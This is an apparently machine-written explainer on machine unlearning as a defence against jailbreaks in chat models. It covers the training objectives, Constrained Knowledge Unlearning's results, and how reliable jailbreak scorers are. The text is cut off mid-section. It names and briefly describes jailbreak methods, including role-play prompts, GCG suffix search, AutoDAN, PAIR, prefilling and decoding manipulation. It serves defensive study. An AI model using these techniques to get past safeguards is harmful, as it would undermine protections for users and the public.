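# Harmful capability that remains after unlearning in chat models, and the choice of unlearning data

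## What is unlearning in a chat model, and why was it expected to stop jailbreaks?

Machine unlearning means trying to make a trained model lose specified knowledge without retraining it from scratch. It first drew interest because of privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that a company delete their data, and a model trained on that data may have memorised it. The cleanest way to comply is to retrain the model on the remaining data, but this costs far too much for a large language model, the kind of system behind a chat assistant. Researchers instead adjust the existing model's weights (the numbers learned in training) with a short round of further training.

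Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, were among the first to apply unlearning to harmful answers. They took models that readily answered harmful questions and trained them on question-answer pairs to make the harmful answers improbable. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the share of replies that a moderation model flagged as harmful fell from 54% to 2% on the questions used in training, and from 51.5% to 1% on harmful questions held back for testing. Most replies from the unlearned models were blank space or nonsense. Yao, Xu and Liu accepted this because training only on bad examples gives a model no information about what a good answer looks like. They offered unlearning as a substitute for the usual safety training that needed fewer resources. Later researchers mostly apply it after safety training, as a further defence for chat models that already refuse harmful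 requests.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and the argument for unlearning

An aligned chat model declines when a user asks how to build a bomb. It may list the steps if the same question is put inside a jailbreak, which is a prompt or decoding setting that gets the model to answer what it would normally refuse. The weights are the same in both cases, so the model already had whatever it needed to write the answer when it declined.

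Refusal training explains how this can happen. Its simplest form takes a harmful request $x$ and a written refusal $y_s$, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\theta(y_s \mid x)\right],$$

where $P_\theta(y_s \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the refusal after that request. Training therefore makes a refusal more likely after requests like $x$. The formula has no term for the harmful answer, and it gives no guarantee about a request that looks very different from $x$.

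In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) plotted the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, the lists of numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. Plain harmful questions sat close together. The same questions wrapped in jailbreak prompts formed new clusters farther away, while the harmful answers remained near one another. Answers to a question about bombs involve much the same steps, even though the question can be disguised in endless ways.

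Three papers therefore argue for working on a model's answers rather than its inputs. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) argues that a defender need not find every input that could trigger a harmful reply, as long as the training covers a well-defined set of harmful outputs. *Eraser* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), an early unlearning defence for aligned models, describes the alternative as "an endless cat-and-mouse game" in which each new attack draws out the same knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which tests knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, makes the strongest claim, that an unlearned model is safer even after a successful jailbreak because it no longer has the hazardous knowledge.

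This reasoning assumes that harmful answers are alike. Instructions for making a pipe bomb probably are, because the procedure is fairly fixed. Persuasive articles that lie about the death toll of a genocide vary much more. Zhang, Yang and colleagues give a request of this kind as a hard case, because someone can fabricate the content in so many ways that there is no single body of information to remove. The reasoning also assumes that training removes what the answers share, but a model that only became less likely to produce the answers in the training data would pass many of the same tests.

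### Three kinds of data

The forget set contains the material the model is supposed to unlearn. An entry might pair a question about how to break into a parked car with an answer that lists the steps. Researchers commonly get such answers from an uncensored model, because an aligned one would refuse to write them.

The retain set consists of ordinary examples used in the same training run, such as a question about getting wine out of a tablecloth and a helpful reply. Without it, the model may start to refuse harmless questions or answer them with gibberish. Zhang, Yang and colleagues mixed 1,000 everyday dialogues with only 100 harmful questions.

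Some methods also use an identification dataset to determine, before unlearning starts, which weights can change. *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such method, called Constrained Knowledge Unlearning. It first scores parts of the model by how much they matter for Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. A typical entry would be a request for a thank-you note, together with the finished note. The method then locks the highest-scoring parts by setting the gradients of their weights, the changes that training would otherwise make, to zero. The same examples would also suit a retain set, where they would influence the weights at every step of unlearning.

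### Four training objectives

Below, $x$ is a request, $y$ an answer, $D_f$ the forget set, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability the current model assigns to $y$ given $x$. The subscript "ref" marks the model before unlearning.

**Gradient ascent** is ordinary training run backwards. A language model normally learns by lowering its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the training text. Gradient ascent raises that loss on the forget set, which is the same as minimising

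$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

The objective is to keep making these answers less probable, and it has no stopping point because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a simple classifier and shows that an example it has already forgotten still changes the weights about as strongly as before. The weights drift further with every step until the model writes gibberish about everything, which the paper calls catastrophic collapse.

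Stopping training early is an unreliable way to remove harmful replies without damaging normal answers. In a small model, Yao and colleagues found that the loss on harmful answers rose above 60 after about 200 batches, but the model still gave harmful replies. These stopped only at around 1,000 batches, and by then plain gradient ascent had also ruined the answers to normal questions. Their full method therefore adds a penalty when the model's predictions on normal questions move away from those of the original model. Most later methods keep a similar term.

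**Negative preference optimisation** (NPO) puts a brake on the process. It borrows from preference training, in which a model sees a better and a worse answer to the same question and learns to favour the better one. NPO drops the better answer and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

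The fraction compares the answer's probability now with its probability at the start, and $\beta$ is a positive setting that the researcher chooses. As the fraction approaches zero the loss approaches zero too, so this objective has a floor. The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight,

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}.$$

At the start the two probabilities are equal and $W$ is 1. If the answer then becomes a thousand times less probable, $W$ drops to about 0.002 with $\beta = 1$, and the example hardly affects training. With $\beta = 0.1$, $W$ is still about 0.67, and as $\beta$ goes to zero NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that, in logistic regression, the parameters drift in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under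 NPO. Their language-model experiments used biographies of invented authors, so they tell us more about stability than about removing dangerous knowledge.

**Representation misdirection for unlearning** (RMU) leaves the output probabilities alone and works on hidden states. In the form that Dang, Pham and colleagues, in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, analyse, it minimises

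$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_F}\left\| h_\theta(x_F) - c\,u \right\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_R}\left\| h_\theta(x_R) - h_{\text{ref}}(x_R) \right\|_2^2.$$

Here $h(x)$ is the hidden state at one chosen layer, $x_F$ is a text from the forget set and $x_R$ is one from the retain set. The vector $u$ is random, picked once before training, and $c$ sets its length. The left-hand term moves the hidden state for any hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, and the other term, with strength $\alpha$, holds the hidden states for ordinary text where they were. Later layers then get little usable information from hazardous text, so the model produces wrong or senseless replies with low confidence. The target doesn't have to be random. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) used a direction associated with truthful answers instead, and the model became more truthful on a standard test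 while it unlearned.

RMU-type models looked very robust at first. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for jailbreak text on two hazardous questions, using a model unlearned with a close relative of RMU. The search broke the original 34-billion-parameter model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500. The analysis by Dang and colleagues suggests that such a search could fail even if the knowledge were still somewhere in the weights. If every hazardous prompt leads to nearly the same hidden state, the gradients that guide the search shrink to almost nothing.

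**Circuit breakers** also act on hidden states, but they do without a fixed target. The forget term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CB}} = \text{ReLU}\left(\cos\left(h_{\text{ref}}(x_F),\, h_\theta(x_F)\right)\right).$$

The cosine is 1 when the new hidden state points the same way as the original and 0 when the two are at right angles. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so training turns the new state until it is perpendicular to the original, then stops turning it. A separate term penalises any distance between the old and new hidden states on the retain set. Zou and colleagues put all the weight on the forget term at first, then shift it gradually until the two terms count equally. They preferred this method to RMU's random target partly because $c$ needs a lot of tuning in RMU.

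They also describe their method as interrupting a harmful reply once it has begun, which is a more modest aim than deletion. Zhang, Yang and colleagues nevertheless count circuit breakers as unlearning because harmful answers become far less probable. This broad usage is convenient, but none of the four formulas measures knowledge. Two lower the probability of particular answers, and two shift the internal states that go with particular texts. Experiments are needed to determine whether information disappears as a result.

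### Attacks, question sets and scores

The experiments draw on a fairly standard set of attacks:

- **Fixed role-play prompt (AIM):** one handwritten prompt, reused for every question, casts the model as a character without moral limits.
- **Searched suffix (GCG):** a program with access to the weights follows gradients to find a string of tokens (word fragments) that, added to the question, makes a compliant opening likely.
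- **Evolved prompt (AutoDAN):** a genetic algorithm varies whole prompts and keeps those that work best.
- **Attacker model (PAIR):** a second language model rewrites the request again and again in the light of the target's replies.
- **Forced opening (prefilling):** the attacker supplies the first words of a compliant reply and lets the model continue.
- **Varied decoding (generation exploitation):** the question stays as it is, and the attacker changes the settings by which the model picks its next token.

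Most of the harmful questions come from two collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. AdvBench has 520 short requests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) has 510 "behaviours" across areas such as cybercrime, weapons, harassment and misinformation. The behaviours include 200 plain text requests, 100 requests for copyrighted text, 100 that come with a supporting passage and 110 that come with an image. Unlearning studies tend to use the 200 plain requests, which were modelled partly on AdvBench, so good results on both collections are less independent than they may appear.

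The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that obtain a harmful response. Mazeika and colleagues write it as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\left(f(x_i),\, y\right),$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's reply to the $i$-th attack prompt, $y$ here stands for the behaviour the attacker wants, and the scorer $c$ returns 1 if the reply shows it and 0 if not. Seven harmful replies in 100 attempts make an ASR of 7%. On the full AdvBench set, one harmful reply is 0.19%. The scorer can be a trained classifier or just a list of refusal phrases, in which case any reply without such a phrase counts as a success for the attacker.

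Perplexity asks how improbable the model finds a particular text. For an answer of $n$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right),$$

with $y_{<i}$ standing for the tokens before the $i$-th. If a model gives each of four tokens a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. If it gives each one in a thousand, the perplexity is 1,000. Now leave three tokens at one half and push the remaining one down to one in a hundred million: the perplexity comes to about 168. A few suppressed words can thus account for a very large rise, and the measure concerns only the wording tested.

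Zhang, Yang and colleagues used these tools to compare refusal training with unlearning. Every method used the same 100 HarmBench questions, and none trained on jailbreak prompts. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on those questions. Safe Unlearning is an NPO-type objective with added terms for refusals and the retain set, and perplexity is measured on harmful answers.

| Training | Plain question | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Prefilling | Perplexity |
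|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 20% | 55% | 85% | 67% | 91% | 1.80 |
| Refusal training | 16% | 72% | 77% | 66% | 93% | 1.82 |
| RMU | 0% | 6% | 1% | 10% | 0% | 31,500 |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 1% | 4% | 7% | 0% | 1.95 million |
| Safe Unlearning | 0% | 4% | 3% | 14% | 0% | 1.73 million |

Refusal training had very little effect here, even though it trained the model to refuse exactly these questions, and it left the harmful answers as probable as before. This is the result one would expect from the argument for unlearning. The undefended model is a slightly weak baseline because the researchers had fine-tuned it on harmless dialogues, which can weaken existing refusals.

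Training on 100 refusals without any jailbreak prompts is also a minimal form of refusal training. Li and colleagues tested a stronger form on Llama 2, training the model to refuse attack prompts gathered in advance. The GCG attack then had a 2.31% success rate on AdvBench, compared with 4.23% for their own unlearning method. Lu and colleagues included GCG suffixes among the gathered prompts in their version of this baseline. If Li and colleagues did the same, their result shows that refusal training works well against an attack the developer has already seen, which advocates of unlearning never denied. Those advocates promised protection against attacks nobody had foreseen, but in the table PAIR still succeeds on 7 to 14 of the 100 questions whose answers the models had been trained to unlearn.

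## How does Constrained Knowledge Unlearning work, and what did it leave behind?

Li and colleagues published Constrained Knowledge Unlearning in May 2025. They built it on Eraser, and mainly wanted a simpler fix for a side effect that Lu and colleagues had encountered. Llama 2 originally listed nine uses for potassium nitrate, but after gradient ascent on bomb-making instructions it gave only a vague answer, although the compound also preserves food and fertilises crops.

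Lu and colleagues dealt with this by adding training data. They had GPT-3.5 pick out the things named in each harmful answer, generated ordinary questions about those things, and trained the model to keep answering the questions as it had before. Li and colleagues, who call this "complex and inefficient", dropped the extra data and instead prevented most of the weights from changing.

### Scoring and locking the weights

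The method works on the multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks. Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, followed by an MLP block, which processes each token separately. Earlier research had traced much of a model's factual knowledge to these MLP blocks, so Li and colleagues looked there for the weights to protect.

They borrowed their score from SNIP, a technique for shrinking networks by deleting the least useful weights. For a weight matrix $W$ and the identification dataset $D$, here Alpaca, the score is

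$$I(W) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\,\left|\,W \odot \nabla_W \mathcal{L}(x,y)\,\right|, \qquad \mathcal{L}(x,y) = -\log p(y \mid x),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. The product estimates what deleting a weight would do. If the loss has slope $g$ with respect to a weight $w$, then setting $w$ to zero changes the loss by roughly $-wg$. A weight of 0.02 with a slope of 0.5 therefore scores 0.01, while a much larger weight of 0.3 with a slope of 0.001 scores only 0.0003. Taking the absolute value before averaging means that a weight which helps with one Alpaca answer and hurts another still gets a high score.

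The "neurons" that Li and colleagues score are individual weights. A neuron normally has thousands of weights attached to it, but their formulas refer to $w_{ij}$, a single entry in a weight matrix, and the locking step sets the gradient of that same entry to zero.

In each MLP layer, the method scores the weights by how much they matter for Alpaca's answers and locks the top 80%, so unlearning can change only the remaining 20%. The scoring doesn't use harmful text, so the method locks a weight that matters for a chemistry homework answer even if it matters just as much for a bomb recipe.

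### Unlearning up to a threshold

The forget set pairs the 520 AdvBench requests with harmful answers from an uncensored model. The training objective is gradient ascent with a stopping point:

$$\mathcal{L}_f = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\Big[\sum_{i}\log \pi_\theta\left(y_i \mid T(x),\, y_{<i}\right)\Big], \qquad \mathcal{L} = \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \mathcal{L}_f\right).$$

$\mathcal{L}_f$ is a logarithm of probabilities, so it is negative, and training pushes it further down. When it reaches $-\lambda$, the right-hand expression becomes zero, so the gradient vanishes and training stops making the harmful answers less probable. Li and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1.5 and made one pass through the data in batches of four, which gives 130 updates with one answer per request.

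The Constrained Knowledge Unlearning paper takes its objective and the function $T$ from Eraser but never defines $T$. In Eraser, $T$ puts random text before and after the request to imitate a jailbreak prompt. When Lu and colleagues left out the random text, the success rate of the fixed role-play prompt (AIM) rose from 0.57% to 3.84%.

Both groups tested on AdvBench and on AdvExtent, which Lu and colleagues made from it. They summarised AdvBench as 139 topics and worded each in three new ways, such as a request to "share a comprehensive outline" of it. This gave 417 questions that were new to the model but covered topics it had already seen.

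### How Li and colleagues chose the settings

The settings came from experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Li and colleagues measured usefulness by average accuracy on five standard tests of common sense, inference and elementary science. They measured safety with a simplified version of the searched-suffix attack (GCG), reusing three suffixes from an earlier study to avoid running a new search.

The researchers first compared unlearning on all the weights, on only the weights outside the MLP blocks, and on only the MLP blocks. Training only the MLP blocks gave the lowest attack success rate and the accuracy closest to the original model's.

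Next they varied the share of locked weights. The attack succeeded least often when 80% were locked, which they describe as more than a threefold improvement over the other settings. They suggest that a poorly chosen share either changes the model too little or disturbs useful knowledge.

Li and colleagues then trained groups of four neighbouring layers at different depths. Attack success first fell and then rose as they moved deeper into the network. Accuracy was highest when they trained layers 8 to 12 of the model's 32. If that means four layers, about 108 million weights could change, or 1.6% of the model. They report that accuracy fell by about 0.15% and safety improved more than fourfold. Neither figure matches their main results, in which suffix attacks on Llama 2 become 2.7 times less successful on AdvBench and 2.4 times less successful on AdvExtent, and average accuracy drops by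 only 0.03 points.

The comparison between scored and random locking matters most for the method, since the score is its main new ingredient.

| Which weights to lock | Suffix attack success | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring 80% | 1.20% | 57.85 |
| Random selection | 2.16% | 57.42 |

These percentages only fit a test on AdvExtent, where they correspond to 5 and 9 questions out of 417. A difference of four questions is weak evidence that one selection method is better than the other. Li and colleagues also overstate the damage from random selection. They write that it noticeably reduced the model's ability to give coherent and relevant replies, but accuracy with random selection is only 0.12 points below the original model's 57.54. The version that selects by score is more accurate than the original, which is odd because they report a small loss for this method elsewhere.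 In the main results, it has a success rate of 1.68% and an accuracy of 57.51. The two sets of numbers may come from different training runs, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

They tried values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 2.5. Below 1, neither safety nor accuracy changed. Above 1, attacks succeeded less often but accuracy declined, so they chose 1.5 as the best balance.

### What still got through

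The main results compare Constrained Knowledge Unlearning (CKU) with several other methods on two models. The table shows attack success rates in percent for the original models, refusal fine-tuning, and CKU. The varied-decoding attack uses MaliciousInstruct, a separate set of 100 harmful instructions.

| Attack and questions | Llama-2-7B-Chat, original | Refusal fine-tuning | CKU | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, original | Refusal fine-tuning | CKU |
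|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play prompt, AdvBench | 3.27 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 3.08 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| Role-play prompt, AdvExtent | 10.79 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 9.83 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Suffixes, AdvBench | 11.54 | 2.31 | 4.23 | 9.04 | 1.92 | 2.69 |
| Suffixes, AdvExtent | 4.08 | 0.96 | 1.68 | 3.60 | 0.96 | 1.20 |
| Evolved prompts, AdvBench | 20.77 | 8.85 | 6.54 | 18.65 | 6.54 | 5.96 |
| Evolved prompts, AdvExtent | 27.10 | 16.07 | 12.71 | 24.46 | 13.91 | 9.83 |
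| Varied decoding, no system prompt | 92 | 81 | 71 | 91 | 77 | 69 |
| Varied decoding, system prompt | 19 | 9 | 7 | 17 | 7 | 6 |

After unlearning, the role-play prompt on AdvBench with Llama 3 is the only tested combination with no successful attacks. That attack was already weak, succeeding in 16 of 520 attempts against the original model.

Refusal fine-tuning beats Constrained Knowledge Unlearning on suffix attacks in all four comparisons, probably because the fine-tuning data already included such attacks. For this baseline, Li and colleagues used the parameters of Lu and colleagues, who had also trained it on evolved prompts. The unlearned models still did better against evolved prompts. On Llama 2 and AdvBench, 34 questions got through after unlearning and 46 after refusal fine-tuning.

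Two other unlearning methods came much closer to CKU on the same test, where 36 questions succeeded against Safe Unlearning and 37 against circuit breakers. Eraser was further behind, with 48, but it did slightly better than CKU on one suffix test, with 6 successes against 7. Li and colleagues also write that CKU outperforms all the baselines under varied decoding, but Eraser matches it at 7% on Llama 2 with a system prompt. They cite AdvExtent as evidence for this claim, although their table lists MaliciousInstruct as the question set for the attack.

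After unlearning, attacks that vary the decoding settings still succeed far more often than the other attacks. Li and colleagues used up to 21 settings, which can give an attacker many tries at each question. Adding a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message, to the original Llama 2 cut the success rate of these attacks from 92% to 19%, while unlearning without a system prompt cut it only to 71%.

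The unlearned model's success rate is 71% without a system prompt and 7% with one. The weights are the same in both cases, so for most of these questions the low score with a system prompt must come from how the model responds to the instruction rather than from missing knowledge. Some of the replies counted in the 71% may be harmless, because the scorer counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. MaliciousInstruct was also not in the forget set, so there was less reason to expect the model to have lost the answers.

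Unlearning hardly changed the models' ordinary abilities. Average accuracy went from 57.54 to 57.51 on Llama 2 and from 61.24 to 61.18 on Llama 3. The published paper adds a test of open-ended writing, Arena-Hard, in which the scores of three models moved by 0.1 or 0.2 points, well inside the margin of error. Li and colleagues give no attack results for the third model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their claim to beat the baselines on nearly all usefulness tests is too strong, since circuit breakers score higher on three of the six tests for Llama 2, although one of those differences amounts to a single question out of 500.

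This preservation matters because general damage to a model might also lower attack rates. Lu and colleagues tried gradient ascent on random strings of tokens, which contain no harmful knowledge. It cut the success rate of the role-play prompt from 19.61% to 5.38%, apparently because it damaged the model's general ability to follow instructions, and average accuracy fell by almost two points. When they added their training terms for keeping ordinary abilities, accuracy recovered and the attack succeeded 19.03% of the time. Constrained Knowledge Unlearning lowers the attack rates without comparable damage, so such damage is unlikely to be the main reason they fall.

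### The authors' explanation

Li and colleagues open their paper with a drawing of a partly successful defence, in which an unlearned model responds that it doesn't know how to kill someone but then gives some advice anyway. They attribute the attacks that still succeed to harmful content in the knowledge that the method protects. The score picks out weights that matter for Alpaca, but some of those weights also support harmful answers, and locking leaves them unchanged.

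They propose expanding the identification dataset to cover "a broader range of knowledge, with less emphasis on harmful content", which they say could give better results. They tested neither the explanation nor the remedy. All the reported scoring used Alpaca, and they ran no experiment to check the locked weights for harmful knowledge.

The explanation is plausible, because knowledge often has both harmless and harmful uses. For example, a model that can describe how potassium nitrate is used in fertilisers and pyrotechnics must keep some knowledge that a bomb-maker would also want. But the explanation also implies that locking fewer of the important weights should let unlearning remove more harmful content, and the experiments on settings show no sign of this.

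At locking rates below 80%, unlearning could change more of the network, yet the suffix attack succeeded more often. Under random locking, about four in five of the 20% of weights left free would belong to the highest-scoring group, which scored locking would have protected. Unlearning could therefore alter many weights that matter for Alpaca, but 9 questions got through, compared with 5 under scored locking. The difference is small enough to be chance, but if the explanation were right, fewer questions should have got through under random locking.

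These results don't refute it either. All the runs presumably used the same threshold, so a run with more free weights would not be expected to push the harmful answers further down. The loss at the end of training would be more informative, but Li and colleagues don't report it. If it showed that the free weights had failed to bring the answers to the threshold, that would suggest the locked weights were preserving them.

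### Could the forget set be too narrow?

Lu and colleagues had a different explanation for the attacks that survived Eraser. They thought that the forget set covered only part of the model's harmful knowledge and that a broader set might reduce what remained. Missing topics can't fully explain the attacks that survived Constrained Knowledge Unlearning, because its forget set was AdvBench itself. Evolved prompts still succeeded on 6.54% of AdvBench, or about 34 requests whose answers the model had been trained to forget.

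A narrower version of the argument could. For each request, the forget set contains an answer written by another model. Llama 2 might describe a different method, or the same method differently, and training on one answer may not affect the others. Li and colleagues rely on answers to the same question being similar, which will be truer of some requests than of others.

Comparing results on AdvExtent and AdvBench helps estimate how much the wording of the request matters. On Llama 2, unlearning removed 69% of the successful evolved-prompt attacks on AdvBench, but only 53% on AdvExtent. If it had worked equally well on both, attacks would have succeeded on about 36 AdvExtent questions instead of 53. On Llama 3, the same calculation gives 33 instead of 41. Unfamiliar wording therefore seems to account for between a fifth and a third of the attacks that still succeeded on AdvExtent. This estimate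 is rough because the two question sets also differed in difficulty for the original models.

### Where training stops

The code almost certainly applied the threshold of 1.5 to the average loss per token, although the printed formula sums the logarithms over all the tokens without dividing by their number. If the original model had a loss of 1 on each token of a 100-token answer, the summed $\mathcal{L}_f$ would start at −100, already past the stopping point of −1.5. The objective would then be zero from the first update, and the "unlearned" model would be identical to the original, which is inconsistent with the reported change in attack results.

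The experiment with different values of $\lambda$ supports this. At $\lambda = 0$ the objective is always zero, so no training takes place. Li and colleagues found no change in safety or accuracy for values below 1, and improvements in safety above 1. We would expect this if the original model's average loss on the harmful answers was a little over 1 per token, because the loss would already exceed any smaller threshold and no training would take place.

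Related work also uses a per-token scale. Lu and colleagues print a sum in their formula too, but their plotted values of $\mathcal{L}_f$ are around −3 when the role-play attack stops working, which is far too small in magnitude for the total over a full answer. The released code for the earlier gradient-ascent method in *LLM Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) divides the loss by the number of answer tokens. Neither is direct evidence about the code of Li and colleagues, but both make a per-token average the natural reading.

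On that reading, training stops when perplexity on the harmful answers reaches

$$e^{1.5} \approx 4.5.$$

The model is then about as uncertain as if it were choosing between four or five equally likely tokens at each step. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues used a different model and different answers, but the other unlearning methods ended with far higher perplexities there, at 31,500 or more.

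The change from the original model is smaller still. If the average loss started just above 1, training only had to raise it by about 0.5, which would lower the typical probability of each token from roughly 37% to 22%. The exact wording of a 100-token answer would become less probable by a factor of $e^{50}$, but the user doesn't need the exact wording, and the model could easily write a close paraphrase.

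The rise may also be uneven across tokens. In a 100-token answer, making five tokens 22,000 times less probable each would account for the whole increase of 0.5, with the other 95 unchanged. Gradient ascent tends to produce this kind of unevenness because its push against a token is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability, so tokens that are already improbable get the strongest push. For an aligned model, these would include the opening words of a compliant answer, such as "Sure, here is". Training could therefore make a compliant opening much rarer and leave the instructions that follow mostly intact. This would be consistent with the threshold, but whether it happened is unknown.

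Some answers may have received no direct training. The code presumably applies the threshold to each batch of four answers, and if a batch is already past the threshold when training reaches it, the gradient is zero. Training makes only one pass through the data, so it never returns to those four answers. They could still become less probable through training on similar answers, but some of the 34 surviving requests might have come from such batches.

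Early stopping is therefore an alternative to the authors' explanation, and their own experiments support it better. Raising $\lambda$ reduced the success of suffix attacks even though the locked weights and the identification dataset stayed the same. In Eraser, Lu and colleagues saw the success rate of the role-play attack fall to 0% at a threshold of 3, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 20.

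Raising the threshold further damages ordinary abilities. Eraser's general performance recovered fully only at thresholds of 1 and 2, even with extra training to restore it, and Li and colleagues also saw accuracy decline above 1. Better protection of useful knowledge might make a higher threshold practical, and the identification dataset would then matter. However, for thresholds above 1.5, Li and colleagues report results only for the attack with three ready-made suffixes, not for evolved prompts or varied decoding, where the remaining harmful capability was greatest.

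## Does a nonzero attack success rate show that harmful knowledge survived?

A nonzero attack success rate does not show on its own that harmful knowledge survived. Locked weights and early stopping could both explain harmful answers, but Li and colleagues never established how many of the successes they counted were harmful. Evolved prompts succeeded against the unlearned Llama 2 on 34 of the 520 AdvBench requests, but a success meant only that the reply contained none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals. Some of those replies may have been useless, and even a fluent, detailed one may have been wrong.

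### Three ways to score a reply

Suppose that baking is the forbidden subject and a user asks for a sourdough recipe. Keyword matching, the method Li and colleagues used, would treat four possible replies like this:

| Reply | Verdict | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| "I cannot help with baking." | Refusal | Nothing |
| "Bread has a long history. Gather your ingredients and follow each step with care." | Successful attack | Nothing |
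| "flour the the oven of of ]] loaf" | Successful attack | Nothing |
| "I'm sorry your last loaf was flat. Mix 500 g of flour with 350 g of water and 100 g of starter." | Refusal | Most of a recipe |

Garbled replies matter most here because unlearning often produces them. A keyword scorer would have counted nearly all the blank or nonsensical replies from Yao and colleagues' models as successful attacks.

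*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compares a list of 31 refusal phrases with human labels on 200 replies from 32 models. The list matched the human labels on 77.5% of the replies, and GPT-4o, used as a judge, matched them on 94.0%. The list appears to have caught only 56% of the refusals. If so, about 29% of the replies it classed as compliant were refusals that used different wording. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the number of tokens the model generates can shift the success rate under keyword matching by up to 30%.

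HarmBench's classifier, which Mazeika and colleagues built by fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, reads the request together with the reply. It counts an attack as successful if the model did what the attacker wanted or clearly tried to. If the request is for a program that records keystrokes, code that doesn't work still counts. They chose this rule to separate a model's safety training from its ability, which makes sense for testing refusals. The rule is a poor fit for unlearning because a model that has forgotten a procedure and confidently invents one would count as fully jailbroken.

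The third option is to give a general-purpose language model a rubric. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, have the judge decide whether the model refused, then rate how specific and how convincing the reply is. The score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2},$$

where "refused" is 0 or 1, and the ratings, given from 1 to 5, are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The vague reply about bread might get 1 for specificity and 2 for being convincing, which makes 0.125. This handles empty answers much better than a keyword list does. But a convincing reply need not be true, so a well-written invention can still score highly.

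### How often the scorers are wrong

Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 replies that four models gave to 60 forbidden requests, using 17 jailbreaks. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching overstated harmfulness by 0.484 on average. It also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order (its correlation with the human ranking was −0.39). The HarmBench classifier overstated harmfulness by only 0.013 on average, and Souly and colleagues' own rubric by 0.012. Errors in opposite directions cancel in these averages, and even the rubric gave an average score of 0.039 to replies that the raters considered completely harmless.

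The size of the keyword error won't carry over directly to other experiments, because many of the 17 jailbreaks disguised the request or translated it into an uncommon language, which tends to produce rambling replies. The result still shows how much a keyword score can differ from a human one.

Later comparisons give error rates for individual verdicts. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, used 596 replies that Mazeika and colleagues had collected and labelled. *JailMeter* (2026) introduces a harder set of 330 replies, with plain refusals removed. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six scorers on that set and on another of 400 replies. The best scorer, JADES, splits a request into weighted sub-questions and checks the reply against each. Most of the percentages below are calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy these papers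 report.

| Scorer and test | Failed attacks counted as successes | Successful attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, Gao | 16% | 3% |
| HarmBench classifier, *JailMeter* | 21% | 19% |
| Phi-3.5-mini as judge, Gao | 13% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge, Gao | 1% | 83% |
| JADES, Mu, 400 replies | 5.8% | 9% |
| JADES, Mu, 330 replies | 3.9% | 8% |

In the *JailMeter* test, 53 of the 112 replies that the HarmBench classifier counted as successes were not successes. The choice of judge model matters as much as the scoring method. The StrongREJECT rubric missed about three quarters of the successful attacks in that test, but only about 11% when Mu applied it to the same set with a different judge model. Mu also notes that each of the two sets came from researchers who had proposed one of the scorers, so the set and the scorer may rest on the same assumptions about what success means.

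### Harmful answers that are wrong

A correct verdict that a reply is harmful leaves open whether the instructions would work. Few people are qualified to check a bomb recipe. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making harmless subjects forbidden. They trained or instructed Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions in mathematics or biology, used jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

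$$\text{JTax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil} - \text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}.$$

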